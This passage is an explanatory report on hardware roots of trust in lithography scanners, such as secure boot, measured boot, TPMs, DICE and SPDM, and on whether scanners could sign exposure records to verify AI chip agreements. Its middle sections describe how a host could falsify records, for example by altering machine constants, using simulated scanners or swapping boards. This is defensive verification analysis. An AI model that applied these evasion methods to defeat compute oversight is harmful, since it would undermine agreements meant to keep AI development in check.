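# Hardware roots of trust in lithography scanners: can a chipmaking machine vouch for its own exposure records?

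## What would it mean for a scanner to vouch for its own records?

A lithography scanner uses light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. It also logs which wafer it exposed, through which mask, when, and with what settings. A hardware root of trust is a small piece of hardware and fixed code that everyone has to assume works correctly, because all the device's other security checks depend on it. Phones and servers commonly contain one. In principle, a root of trust inside a scanner would let the machine sign its log so that an outsider could check it, much as a bank checks a card payment.

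Interest in scanners that can vouch for their own records comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, and many of the proposals would track or limit their production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If every new chip came under control as it left the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This approach depends on knowing what the chip factories, or fabs, really make. But the company or state that holds the scanner (the host)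 is the party under suspicion, and it could alter the log before the outside party that has to judge it (the verifier) sees it.

### What a scanner does

*What is Lithography?* (Leung, 2025) describes how light projects a circuit pattern from a photomask, a precise template, onto a photosensitive coating on the wafer. A scanner exposes the wafer one small rectangle, or field, at a time. The mask and wafer move in sync past a narrow band of light, then the wafer shifts to the next field, and this repeats until the whole wafer is patterned. Other machines then develop the coating and etch or deposit material, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer.

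Two families of scanner make advanced chips. The relevant deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and focus it with lenses. Immersion versions hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which almost every material absorbs, so they need mirrors instead of lenses. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) puts the price of an EUV machine at $150–400 million. The Dutch company ASML makes all EUV machines and ships 90 per cent of immersion DUV machines. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, by Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate.

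A shorter wavelength prints finer features in one exposure. A chipmaker without EUV can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer two, three or four times, which is called multi-patterning. This is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with EUV, and more of the wafers come out defective. Even so, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was selling chips of the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 without any EUV machines. When Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built an EUV prototype, the think tank CNAS argued in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that the older machines were still the more urgent concern, because the prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030.

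Scanner time therefore limits chip output. A machine that handles 275 wafers an hour would make about 2.4 million passes in a year of nonstop running. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on an immersion machine the dozen or so finest layers need two to four passes each, so a finished wafer takes very roughly 100 passes. One scanner doing all of that work could finish about 24,000 wafers a year. Real fabs do worse than this, and they send the coarser layers to cheaper machines. Even so, Fedasiuk and Torres judge that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million processor dies (individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026.

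### What the record contains and what a false one could hide

An exposure record is the scanner's data on an exposure: the wafer, mask, field, light dose, time and settings. A verifier can learn more from these records than from a wafer count. The mask's identity points to the chip design. Several closely aligned exposures of one layer suggest multi-patterning, and therefore an advanced chip. The times show when the machine was idle.

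Each of those items could be falsified. A host could delete wafers from the log, enter the mask for an AI chip under the name of a phone chip, or log two weeks of production as maintenance. In about fifteen days, one machine at full speed could make the roughly 100,000 passes needed for a thousand unreported wafers. A standard wafer has room for around sixty dies of the largest size a scanner can print. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, and at that rate the thousand wafers would still give about 12,000 working dies.

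### Roots of trust, with a bank card as the example

The chip on a bank card holds a secret key that never leaves it. When a customer pays, the shop's terminal sends the chip the amount and a fresh random number. The chip computes a code from these and its key, and the bank, which holds a matching key, checks the code. Someone who records the exchange gains little, because the next payment will use a different number. To copy the card, a thief would have to extract the key from the chip itself.

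The scanner's counterpart to that chip would be a secure module, a tamper-resistant chip or sealed unit that holds signing keys and is built to keep them secret even from whoever has it. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has been changed even slightly.

A signature alone would not get the verifier very far. A scanner runs a large amount of software on several internal computers, and altered software could simply pass the module false data to sign. Engineers have two standard defences, which work during start-up, when a small fixed program loads a larger one, which loads the next, and so on:

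- In secure boot, each stage runs the next only if it carries a valid signature from an approved party, usually the manufacturer. Altered software does not start.
- In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Measured boot blocks nothing, but it lets others see afterwards what ran.

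A device can use both. The secure module then signs the recorded hashes and the device's identity, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The verifier compares each hash with a reference value, the hash that the approved software or settings should produce. If they match and the root of trust worked correctly, the approved software was running.

### The host as adversary

A scanner's owner might not want it to work properly, whereas a bank card's owner normally does. Nuclear inspectors know this situation well, and the word "host" comes from their field. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), a paper on warhead inspection, uses it for the weapon's owner, who has a strong incentive to cheat the measurement and may have sole access to the measuring equipment while certifying it. There is little precedent for trusting software under such an owner's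 control. Under New START, which limited deployed American and Russian warheads, inspectors mostly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a calibration source, and did little or no testing for software tampering.

Writers on AI agreements generally assume that the opponent is a state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect well-resourced states to attempt subversion. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) add that the main attackers would be the participating states themselves. These states would already know how the oversight system works, so keeping its design secret would protect very little.

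A scanner's host has further advantages. It keeps the machine for years, and as a chipmaker it already has the staff and instruments to examine silicon at the scale where a secure module stores its keys. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which discusses AI chips, reports the general view among hardware-security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and its checks on signed software. It proposes inspecting the chips afterwards, since most such attacks do physical damage that would be very hard to hide. A scanner's module might therefore not have to resist attack forever, provided that an attack leaves marks and someone inspects the module for them.

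Tampering with scanners is also a real concern. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools to make 7-nanometre chips on older ASML equipment. The same machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often do it on site. Those visits could help a verifier, because an outsider regularly opens the machine. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to stop the visits so that the machines wear out, and it would be hard to do that while also using the visits for verification.

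### Four claims that a verifier might want

"The record is genuine" can mean at least four things, and a record can pass on one of them while failing on another.

- The record came from this machine. A signature supports this as long as the key exists only inside this scanner's module. If the host extracts the key, any computer can produce perfect-looking records. A serial number in the log is no substitute: Scher and Thiergart note that on AI chips basic serial numbers do not stand up to an adversary.
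- The approved software produced it. Attestation is the evidence for this. Without it, a host could leave the key alone and feed the module from a modified program.
- It matches what the scanner exposed. Approved software will faithfully log a wrong input, for instance if the host puts a false label on a mask. Bank cards have the same weakness: the chip signs whatever amount the terminal sends, which need not be the amount on the screen.
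- Nothing is missing. Every record handed over could be true while the incriminating ones stay behind.

Completeness differs from the other properties because much of the evidence for it lies outside the machine. If the module numbers its records, a deleted record leaves a gap, but numbering can't reveal wafers exposed while the module was disconnected or on another scanner. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists three ways to make chips in secret: under-reporting the output of declared machines, running undeclared machines in a declared fab, and building an undeclared fab. Signed records address only under-reporting. For undeclared machines and fabs, Baker suggests inspections, checks of building plans for hidden rooms, monitoring of what fabs and their suppliers buy and sell, and intelligence gathering. Scanners that a state built itself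 would be a particular problem, because that state would control the design of any root of trust inside them.

### How far the idea has got

No published design appears to exist for a scanner that attests to its own exposure records, but several proposals come close in different ways.

The simplest method is to count machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it can make. This doesn't rely on the machines' own records, but it measures only capacity, and a fab that could make a million AI chips may be making parts for cars. Inspection is the usual way to find out what a fab is making. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes visits to check that a fab stays under a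 maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year, and the tracking of materials and equipment, including EUV machines, as moderately feasible in one to three years. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, all of which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks.

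Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals has no category for records kept by the manufacturing equipment. Six of the proposals include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. The most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), names lithography machines as controlled equipment and would halt AI chip production at any facility that nobody can monitor, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex still to be written.

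The closest proposal to exposure records is Baker's suggestion to install in-line instruments on chipmaking machines, or on their power supplies, to catch under-reported production. Baker judges that a package of measures including these instruments could detect each attempted diversion of chips with at least 90 per cent probability. Baker does not discuss what the instruments would measure or how they would resist tampering by the fab's owner, and presents the whole scheme as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a policy recommendation.

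Aarne and Petrie consider controlling the machines as well as watching them. They propose pairing each AI chip with a security chip, the guarantee processor, and worry that someone could corrupt it during manufacture. One of their safeguards is to lock the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other. They offer this as a possibility for the plants that make the guarantee processor, and do not work out the mechanism. Such a lock would need much the same foundations as a signed record, because a host that could replace the scanner's software could remove the lock as easily as it could rewrite the log. For other fabs, they suggest registering the equipment and using random inspections to confirm that each machine is on its registered production line.

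Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to verify that a fab has made a chip faithfully, from design through manufacture. They found that no single technique gives enough protection and recommended several layers, with neutral third parties as verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. Privacy would matter for scanners too, since hosts will object that exposure settings are trade secrets.

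The chip industry has its own reasons to want part of this. In *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof*, the trade association SEMI argues that fabs need evidence of which software is running on their production tools after years of patches, repairs and remote support, and warns that a patch harmless on an office computer can disrupt a tool's timing. This is close to a request for attestation, except that the fab would be the verifier, guarding against intruders, instead of the party being verified. In 2026, during a dispute over whether one of ASML's EUV machines had reached China, the news site Silicon Canals relayed reports that the company's telemetry can detect interruptions, abnormal behaviour or a lost connection anywhere in its EUV fleet. Such a system could show that a scanner had stopped reporting, but the reports do not address whether its data would remain accurate if the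 customer tried to corrupt them.

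## Which computers inside a scanner would have to be trusted?

Several computers inside a scanner handle each fact before it reaches the log, and a host that wanted to falsify the records could tamper with any of them. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a record to be true. A small trusted computing base is easier to check, but it may leave out the part that the host has tampered with.

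### The control system

In *Photolithography Control System*, Zhang and Huang (2024) of the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics describe the computers in lithography machines in general, partly from practical experience. In their account, a central workstation directs dozens of subsystems, each with at least one processor and helper chips. Separate subsystems load the wafers and masks, move them during exposure, control the light and the lens, align each wafer with the mask, and measure the height of the wafer's surface.

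The processors differ widely. SPARC processors, once common in Sun workstations, handle high-level control, and ordinary x86 processors running Windows do measurement and monitoring. PowerPC processors do low-level control under VxWorks, an operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. Digital signal processors (DSPs), which specialise in rapid arithmetic, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a file, do the fastest work. As a rule of thumb, Zhang and Huang recommend hardware for responses needed within a millisecond and say software is adequate for those that can take more than 50 milliseconds.

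Three sets of connections link the parts. Ethernet carries most of the data. Serial cables, an older and slower type of link, are used for troubleshooting and for loading firmware, the software stored on each subsystem's own boards. A synchronisation bus carries a trigger signal from a master board so that other boards respond together, because software alone could not coordinate the laser and the moving stages precisely enough. The serial cables are a security concern because they give access to a subsystem without going through the main network. Zhang and Huang do not describe any check on firmware loaded this way. If a board makes no such check, anyone with the right cable and file could change what it does.

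Zhang and Huang put the control software at more than 35 million lines of code, about twice the size of the Linux kernel they compare it with. They cite no source for this number, which matches one that ASML gave more than a decade earlier. The slides *Applying Software Product Line Engineering Techniques to Develop Simulators* (Nagy and Cleophas, 2011) list 35 million lines, more than 20 computing nodes and more than 200 processes (running programs) for ASML's scanners. The software ran on a Sun computer and seven racks of PowerPC boards.

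Newer figures are less complete. *Performance Estimation of a Processor Module in the Real-Time Motion Control Platform* (Voskes, 2018), a master's thesis written at ASML, describes a main control computer with an Intel Xeon processor running Linux. PowerPC boards still did the motion control, repeating their calculations 20,000 times a second. By 2023 a typical ASML machine had up to thirty computers communicating with one another, according to Bits&Chips' *Taking performance analysis to the system level*. That suggests growth since 2011, although the two counts may not cover the same things. ASML now mentions only "millions of lines of code". The details vary by model and year, but the ASML sources and the Shanghai paper describe the same basic layout, with one main computer above many specialised ones.

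### The path of one exposure

No public document traces an exposure record through a scanner from start to finish. The workflow and timings below come from Zhang and Huang, with some details from the ASML sources. The points where a host could interfere are inferred from that layout.

1. The job arrives. The fab's production-control system tells the scanner what to do, and the chipmaker supplies a recipe, a file of settings for the job. The wafer's number, the mask's name and the layer probably all come from the host's computers at this stage, so they could be false before the scanner has done anything. A scanner that read a code off the mask would have a second source, but the host could print a false code.
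2. A robot loads the wafer. Sensors in the wafer handler are the first components to detect that a physical wafer is present. Nagy and Cleophas mention presence sensors and a light-beam sensor that can show when a wafer is off-centre. Altered firmware in the handler could leave a wafer out of the count.
3. The scanner measures the wafer. It has two stages, so it can measure one wafer while exposing another. The alignment subsystem finds the wafer's position relative to the mask, and another sensor maps the height of its surface. The alignment data could also show that the wafer already carries earlier layers. If the host falsified the measurements that guide the exposure, it would ruin the wafer, but it could leave those alone and change only the copy that goes to the log.
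4. The laser fires. The master board triggers the laser and the boards that move the wafer, the mask and the slit that shapes the light. Pulses follow one another every few hundred microseconds, and the machine captures each pulse's energy about 10 microseconds after the trigger. The dose control board receives this signal through an FPGA and processes it with a DSP, so it is the first component to have the dose. The stage controllers are the first to have the position of the field. A host could interfere with the sensors, their cables, the boards' firmware or their calibration.
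5. The subsystems report. They send their results to the workstation over Ethernet. One field takes some tens of milliseconds, which at these pulse rates means roughly a hundred pulses, so a wafer with sixty fields would produce several thousand energy readings. The record probably keeps a summary of them. Software that handles the messages along the way could change the summary, and a verifier without the original readings could not recalculate it.
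6. The workstation stores the record. This is also an inference, but the workstation is the natural place to combine the results, since it coordinates all the subsystems. The time comes from a clock that the scanner synchronises over the network, and a host that runs the time server could shift it. Anyone with access to the database could edit the record later, unless something had already signed it.

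The facts that would best identify an AI chip, such as the mask and the layer, may therefore start as entries in the host's own systems. The scanner itself measures the dose, timing and position, and it must do so accurately or the chips will fail. But those measurements originate on specialised boards far from the log and pass through a lot of software on the way there.

ASML can log some of that traffic. Its scanner software consists of many components that exchange messages through a shared layer called middleware. *Clearing the critical software path*, by Roos, describes how ASML and its research partners added code to the middleware that logs when each function starts and stops and which messages it sends. ASML built this tracing to find delays, and by 2023 it was part of the production software. The trace could give a verifier a more detailed account to compare with the exposure record.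 But an attacker who controlled the middleware could alter the messages and the trace together.

### Why settings matter as much as code

A scanner can run exactly the approved program and still behave differently, because much of its behaviour depends on settings stored outside the program. Zhang and Huang explain that recompiling all the control software takes more than half an hour and sometimes hours, so engineers put whatever they may need to change into configuration files and a dedicated database. These hold switches for individual features, hardware parameters and huge numbers of machine constants, which are values that describe how a particular machine's parts behave. Voskes reports that blocks of code in ASML's motion control also load some of their parameters from external files.

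An invented example shows how a constant could falsify a record. Suppose that the dose board adds up the energy signal for a field and multiplies it by a constant:

recorded dose = constant × total signal

With a correct constant of 0.03, a total of 1,000 units means a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. If the host halves the constant to 0.015 and requests a dose of 15, the board's target is still 1,000 units. The wafer receives the same light and the chips come out normally, but the record shows 15. The program is unchanged, so its hash still matches the reference value. A false dose might make one layer look like another. A real scanner may well have cross-checks that would expose such a crude change, so the host might have to alter several constants consistently.

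Zhang and Huang's list of settings also includes a "simulation-level setting". They do not explain it, but the name suggests that it controls how much of the machine the software simulates instead of operating. If so, a verifier would want to know the setting's value during production.

A verifier can't expect every scanner to have the same settings, so hashing them along with the programs would not be enough. Each machine needs its own calibration, and engineers change the constants when they replace a part or correct for drift. Recipes are even harder to verify because the chipmaker writes them and may change them often. A verifier would therefore need rules about who may change which settings and within what limits, as well as a protected history of the changes.

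### Three places to draw the boundary

A designer could protect every computer in the scanner, only the workstation that writes the log, or only the boards that control the dose and synchronisation. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these options for a scanner, so what follows is inferred from the machine's architecture.

#### The whole machine

Protecting the whole machine would give the strongest evidence. If every processor ran approved software with acceptable settings, and nobody had altered the messages between them, the record would match what the scanner's sensors reported. It would also link the dose, the stage positions and the wafer count. The record would still not prove that the sensors were measuring the right thing, or that the mask's label was correct.

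The difficulty is the amount of code. *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2023), which uses material from 2003, assumes an average of three errors per thousand lines of scanner code. At that rate, 35 million lines would contain about 105,000 errors. Muller notes that most such faults never show up in use, and only some would help an attacker. But attackers could search for those, and might need only one that let them run their own code after start-up, when the hashes already looked right.

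The verifier would also need an up-to-date list of approved software for every model. *From Nuts to Nodes, along the game trail* (Sytsma, 2022) gives ASML's pace as one patch per quarter. Keeping track of the whole system is hard even for ASML, and would be harder for an outside verifier. About five years ago, ASML set out to move its descriptions of requirements and interfaces from Word and PowerPoint files into connected models, and *ASML's MBSE journey* (Roos, 2026) reports that the work will take several more years. Bits&Chips reported in 2023 that the tracing project worked on the main subsystem but did not yet cover all of the machine's computers, whose clocks can drift apart. Older boards may also have no means of checking the code they load.

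#### The workstation

The workstation would be much easier to protect. In the ASML design that Voskes describes, it is an Intel computer running Linux, and secure boot and measured boot are familiar on such machines. A signature made on the workstation would show that approved software assembled the record from the data it received, and that nobody had edited the record since. That would stop the simplest fraud, in which an employee opens the database and deletes the records of a few wafers.

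It would provide little evidence that the incoming data were true. A host could leave the workstation untouched and change the firmware on the dose board, or put a device on the network that rewrites messages. The host could also replace the scanner itself with a simulation. ASML already runs its real control software this way for testing. Nagy and Cleophas describe simulators that respond to the software's commands with realistic sensor values and can imitate a lost or displaced wafer. Sytsma describes running scanner software on simulators in the cloud, with enough capacity to imitate all the ASML machines in a fab.

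A host with such a simulator could connect the approved workstation to it and collect signed records of harmless phone chips that were never made, while a second workstation, without the verifier's software, ran the real scanner. The host would have to steal or build a good simulator and get the real scanner to accept another controller, both of which are difficult. A state that wanted hidden AI chips badly enough might still think it worth the effort, and the verifier could not detect the deception from the signature on the workstation's records.

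#### The dose and synchronisation boards

The third option is to put protected boards where the scanner coordinates the laser, the stages and the slit. These must act together to make a useful exposure, and Zhang and Huang stress that an exposure fails if their timing slips. The boards could count the pulses and sign the energy readings before the data reached the workstation. They run far less software than the whole machine, and production could not continue if the host simply disconnected them.

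A running total of pulses would make missing production easier to notice. A thousand hidden wafers would require roughly 100,000 exposure passes, which would take around 600 million pulses at sixty fields per wafer and a hundred pulses per field. The verifier would have to allow for pulses used in calibration and test exposures, but a gap that large would be hard to explain.

A pulse looks the same whether it prints an AI chip or a chip for a washing machine, and the dose board does not need data identifying the mask or wafer. The board does depend on its calibration constants and the energy sensor, so the trusted boundary would have to include them too. A state with its own lithography engineers might build a replacement board and use it for secret production while the protected board sat idle with its count unchanged. To rule this out, the verifier would need seals or inspections to confirm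 that the original board was still in place.

A verifier would probably do best to combine the two smaller options. The workstation could sign the full description of each job, and the boards could sign their own totals of pulses and fields, which would have to match the jobs. Someone using a simulated scanner would then have to fake the boards' signatures as well, and someone running the real scanner in secret would add pulses to the totals that no signed job explains. This would be far less work than protecting thirty computers. Neither approach would catch a false mask label.

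### What protects today's scanners

The chip industry's main security standard for equipment is SEMI E187, from January 2022. SEMI describes it as a baseline for operating-system support, network security, protection of individual computers and security monitoring. SEMI's standards are voluntary, though a chipmaker can demand compliance when it buys a machine.

SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2024) explains that the first version of E187 applies only to computers running Windows or Linux. That would include a Linux workstation but leave out the DSPs, the FPGAs and any PowerPC board running VxWorks. According to *SEMI E187*, a guide from the software supplier Kontron AIS, the standard also excludes programmable logic controllers and communication with input and output devices. So it does not cover most of the parts of the scanner that first measure an exposure. In the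 form, SEMI proposed a major revision that would cover more operating systems and internal components and add rules for managing changes to applications. It aimed to approve the revision by the end of 2025.

A newer standard, E191, comes a little closer to attestation. Since October 2024 it has defined how each computer that a supplier connects to the factory network should report its identifier and the name, version and build of its operating system. SEMI does not mention signed evidence in its summary of the standard, and without such evidence an altered computer could report the approved version number. Even an accurate build number would not reveal a changed machine constant.

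Taiwan now offers certificates for equipment that meets E187, under the Ministry of Digital Affairs and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026). An accredited laboratory tests the equipment, a separate body decides whether to certify it, and the certificate lasts three years. The certificate shows that a product met the standard when tested, but a verifier of an AI agreement would need to know what one particular scanner was running when it exposed a particular wafer.

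ASML publishes little about the protections inside its machines. In the *Strategic report* of its annual report for 2025, ASML warns that malware could harm its products and spread to customers' systems, and lists the international security standards its processes are meant to follow, including IEC 62443, which covers industrial control systems. Its job advertisements are more specific. The *Senior Product Security Engineer* advertisement is for a job on a team that builds tools for key management, encryption and authentication, and lists skills including FPGA security and secure chips. The *Product Security Subject Matter Expert* would "define future direction" for controls such as tamper resistance, and the *Product Security Compliance Officer and Penetration Testing Coordinator* would organise simulated attacks on ASML's products.

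These advertisements show that ASML is hiring people who could build much of what a root of trust requires, but not that any scanner in a fab has secure boot or a tamper-resistant module. The stated aims are to keep intruders out and to protect intellectual property. The second aim overlaps with verification, since it can mean protecting ASML's software from the customer who has the machine.

Two EU laws will add legal requirements. One is the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence when someone changes its software or configuration. These requirements resemble part of what a verifier wants, but the regulation exists to prevent injuries, and a scanner's safety functions can be quite separate from its exposure records. Zhang and Huang, for example, describe a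 dedicated safety controller isolated from the main control system.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements more generally. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027. One requirement is to protect data, programs and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised. Because a scanner's user is the host, a machine could comply fully and still let the host rewrite the log. Both laws also concern products placed on the EU market, so they would not directly cover a scanner that ASML ships from the Netherlands to a fab in Taiwan or China. ASML may still find it simpler to build the same protections into every machine.

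## How would secure boot and measured firmware lead to a signed record?

A signature on an exposure record proves little unless the verifier also knows which software requested it. Another program loaded that software at start-up, and earlier code loaded that program. Secure boot and measured boot both start at the beginning of this chain, with the first instruction the computer runs after power-on.

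### From power-on to the logging program

No earlier code can check the first code a computer runs, so manufacturers usually put that code in read-only memory, where later software cannot change it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, describes a computer in which fixed code loads a bootloader, which then chooses and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. On a scanner's workstation, the kernel would then load the program that writes the exposure records.

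In secure boot, the fixed code contains the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it. The code hashes the bootloader and uses the key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel checks the logging program. If any check fails, start-up stops. A fab employee who edited the logging program could not produce a valid signature for the new version, because only the manufacturer has the private key.

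A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the program at some time, but perhaps not recently. If ASML had signed dozens of versions over the years, a host might reinstall an old one with a fault it could exploit. Many devices prevent this by storing a minimum version number and rejecting anything older. Measured boot also helps, because it records which version ran.

In measured boot, each stage sends the next one's hash to a register, a small piece of protected memory. The register is reset to a known value, usually zero, when the machine restarts. After that, software can change it in only one way:

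new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the register stays 32 bytes long however many components are recorded. Software can add to the register but cannot remove anything from it, and a malicious program's hash is recorded before the program starts running.

### A worked example

Real SHA-256 values have up to 78 digits, so this example uses a toy hash. It joins the old register value to a component's two-digit fingerprint and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. In the last two columns, the host has altered the kernel, changing its fingerprint from 17 to 90.

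| Stage | Approved fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint with altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Kernel | 17 | 4117 → 43 | 90 | 4190 → 19 |
| Logging program | 68 | 4368 → 03 | 68 | 1968 → 28 |

The logging program is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 28 instead of 03. In the toy version, a cheat could get the register back to 03 by also installing a logging program with the fingerprint 43, because 1943 leaves a remainder of 3. With SHA-256, finding a program that produces the expected value would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

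The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the computer also keeps an ordinary log of the individual hashes. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the register, the log is accurate. The log doesn't need special protection, since any edit would break the match. With the log, the verifier also doesn't need a list of every acceptable final value. A machine with ten optional components could start in 1,024 combinations, but the verifier would need only ten reference values to check those components in the log.

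### Challenge and reply

The verifier needs the register's value in a form the host cannot forge. It sends a fresh random number with each request, and the secure module signs that number together with the register's value. Because the number changes each time, the host cannot reuse an old reply. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes this exchange for the company's data-centre network cards. An operator sends a 32-byte random number and receives signed measurements to compare with NVIDIA's reference values.

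A fresh reply can still contain old measurements because the register holds those taken at the last start-up, which might have been weeks ago on a machine in constant production.

The verifier also has to know whose key made the signature. The module's maker can issue a certificate for the key, and the scanner's manufacturer can issue a second one stating that it installed this module in this scanner. Without the second certificate, the host could put a genuine module in an ordinary computer and present its reports as the scanner's.

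### A separate chip: the Trusted Platform Module

Many PCs and servers already contain a chip that does this job, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It typically has its own processor and memory and connects to the main computer by a simple electrical link. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the standard, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, and its latest version dates from March 2026.

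A TPM holds the registers and the signing keys. It can sign ordinary data as well as its own reports, so someone might write a false report and have the chip sign it. To prevent this, the standard requires every genuine report to start with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use its reporting key to sign outside data that begins with that marker.

TPMs have a more serious weakness for this purpose. A TPM does not collect measurements itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so another component has to supply them. A host with access to the wires between the processor and the TPM could send the TPM the hashes of approved programs while the computer ran different ones. The root of trust therefore has to include that connection and the fixed code that runs first.

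The TPM also runs its own firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users previously had to assume that this firmware was the expected version. TPMs built to the newer specification can prove cryptographically that it is.

### A secret that depends on the code: DICE

A dose control board may have no TPM and no ordinary operating system. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out DICE, a design for such devices that needs little more than a secret number unique to each device and a way to block access to it. The specification mentions an FPGA's configuration file as one kind of code that DICE can measure, so the design could suit the boards that handle a scanner's dose signal.

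The process works as follows:

1. After a reset, only the DICE hardware or code can read the device secret.
2. DICE hashes the first piece of firmware and combines the hash with the device secret.
3. It blocks access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and gives it the combined value.

The specification allows two formulas for the combination. The more protective is:

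secret₁ = HMAC(device secret, H(first code))

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message so that nobody can work back from the result to the key. As Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains, each layer of software then derives a secret for the next layer and erases its own:

secret₂ = HMAC(secret₁, H(second code))

secret₃ = HMAC(secret₂, H(third code))

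If the host changes the second piece of code, secret₂ and secret₃ both change. The board can use the last secret to generate a signing key, so the altered software gets a different key from the approved software without any part of the board having to detect the change.

The protection depends on who knows the device secret. According to the specification, the manufacturer or owner may know it, depending on how it got into the device. A host that had the secret could combine it with the hash of the approved firmware and calculate the approved key on any computer. A verifier would therefore want evidence that the secret had never left the board.

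A bug that leaked secret₁ would have a similar effect, but the manufacturer could recover by patching the first code. The patch changes the code's hash, which produces a new secret₁ that can't be derived from the old one. Changing DICE itself doesn't have this effect because DICE does not measure its own code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's process for updating it.

The Trusted Computing Group also has rules for debugging ports, which matter on a machine with serial cables for troubleshooting. While debugging is on, an attempt to read the device secret must fail or return an unrelated value.

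### Combining reports from many boards

A scanner could use a TPM in its workstation and DICE on its dose and synchronisation boards, and the verifier would need reports from all of them. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a similar machine, a large network router with a computer in each of its slots. Each computer produces evidence about its own start-up, but only the one in the main slot can communicate with the verifier. It collects the others' evidence, adds a description of the whole router and sends everything to the verifier.

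A scanner's workstation is the obvious candidate for the main slot's role. It could forward each board's signed report unchanged, or it could check the reports and send the verifier one signed summary. Birkholz and colleagues' architecture allows both. A summary would be shorter and reveal less about the machine, but the verifier would have to trust the workstation's software to check the boards properly. If the workstation forwarded the original reports, altered software could withhold a board's report but could not forge one. To detect a missing report, the verifier would need a list of the boards that should be present. The verifier's random number would also have to reach every board, or the workstation could reuse old reports.

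The industry body DMTF standardizes this kind of exchange in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*. One component sends another a random challenge, and the second signs its reply with a private key. The second component can also return signed measurements of its firmware and configuration. SPDM can work with DICE-like designs, in which a permanent key in the device signs a certificate for another key that depends on the current firmware. The certificate can identify that firmware, so altered firmware might still receive a valid certificate, but with the wrong hash.

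The same standard lets components set up an encrypted and authenticated connection. That would stop a device on the scanner's internal network from rewriting messages between a board and the workstation, unless the device had either side's keys.

A verifier would need more than a statement that a board "supports SPDM", because DMTF makes both the identity challenge and the measurements optional. It requires components only to exchange information about versions, capabilities and algorithms. DMTF also warns that nobody should trust a device in a debugging mode that could expose its keys or let someone change its firmware. A verifier's rules for scanners would have to require signed measurements and reject records made in such a mode.

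### Tying the record to the firmware

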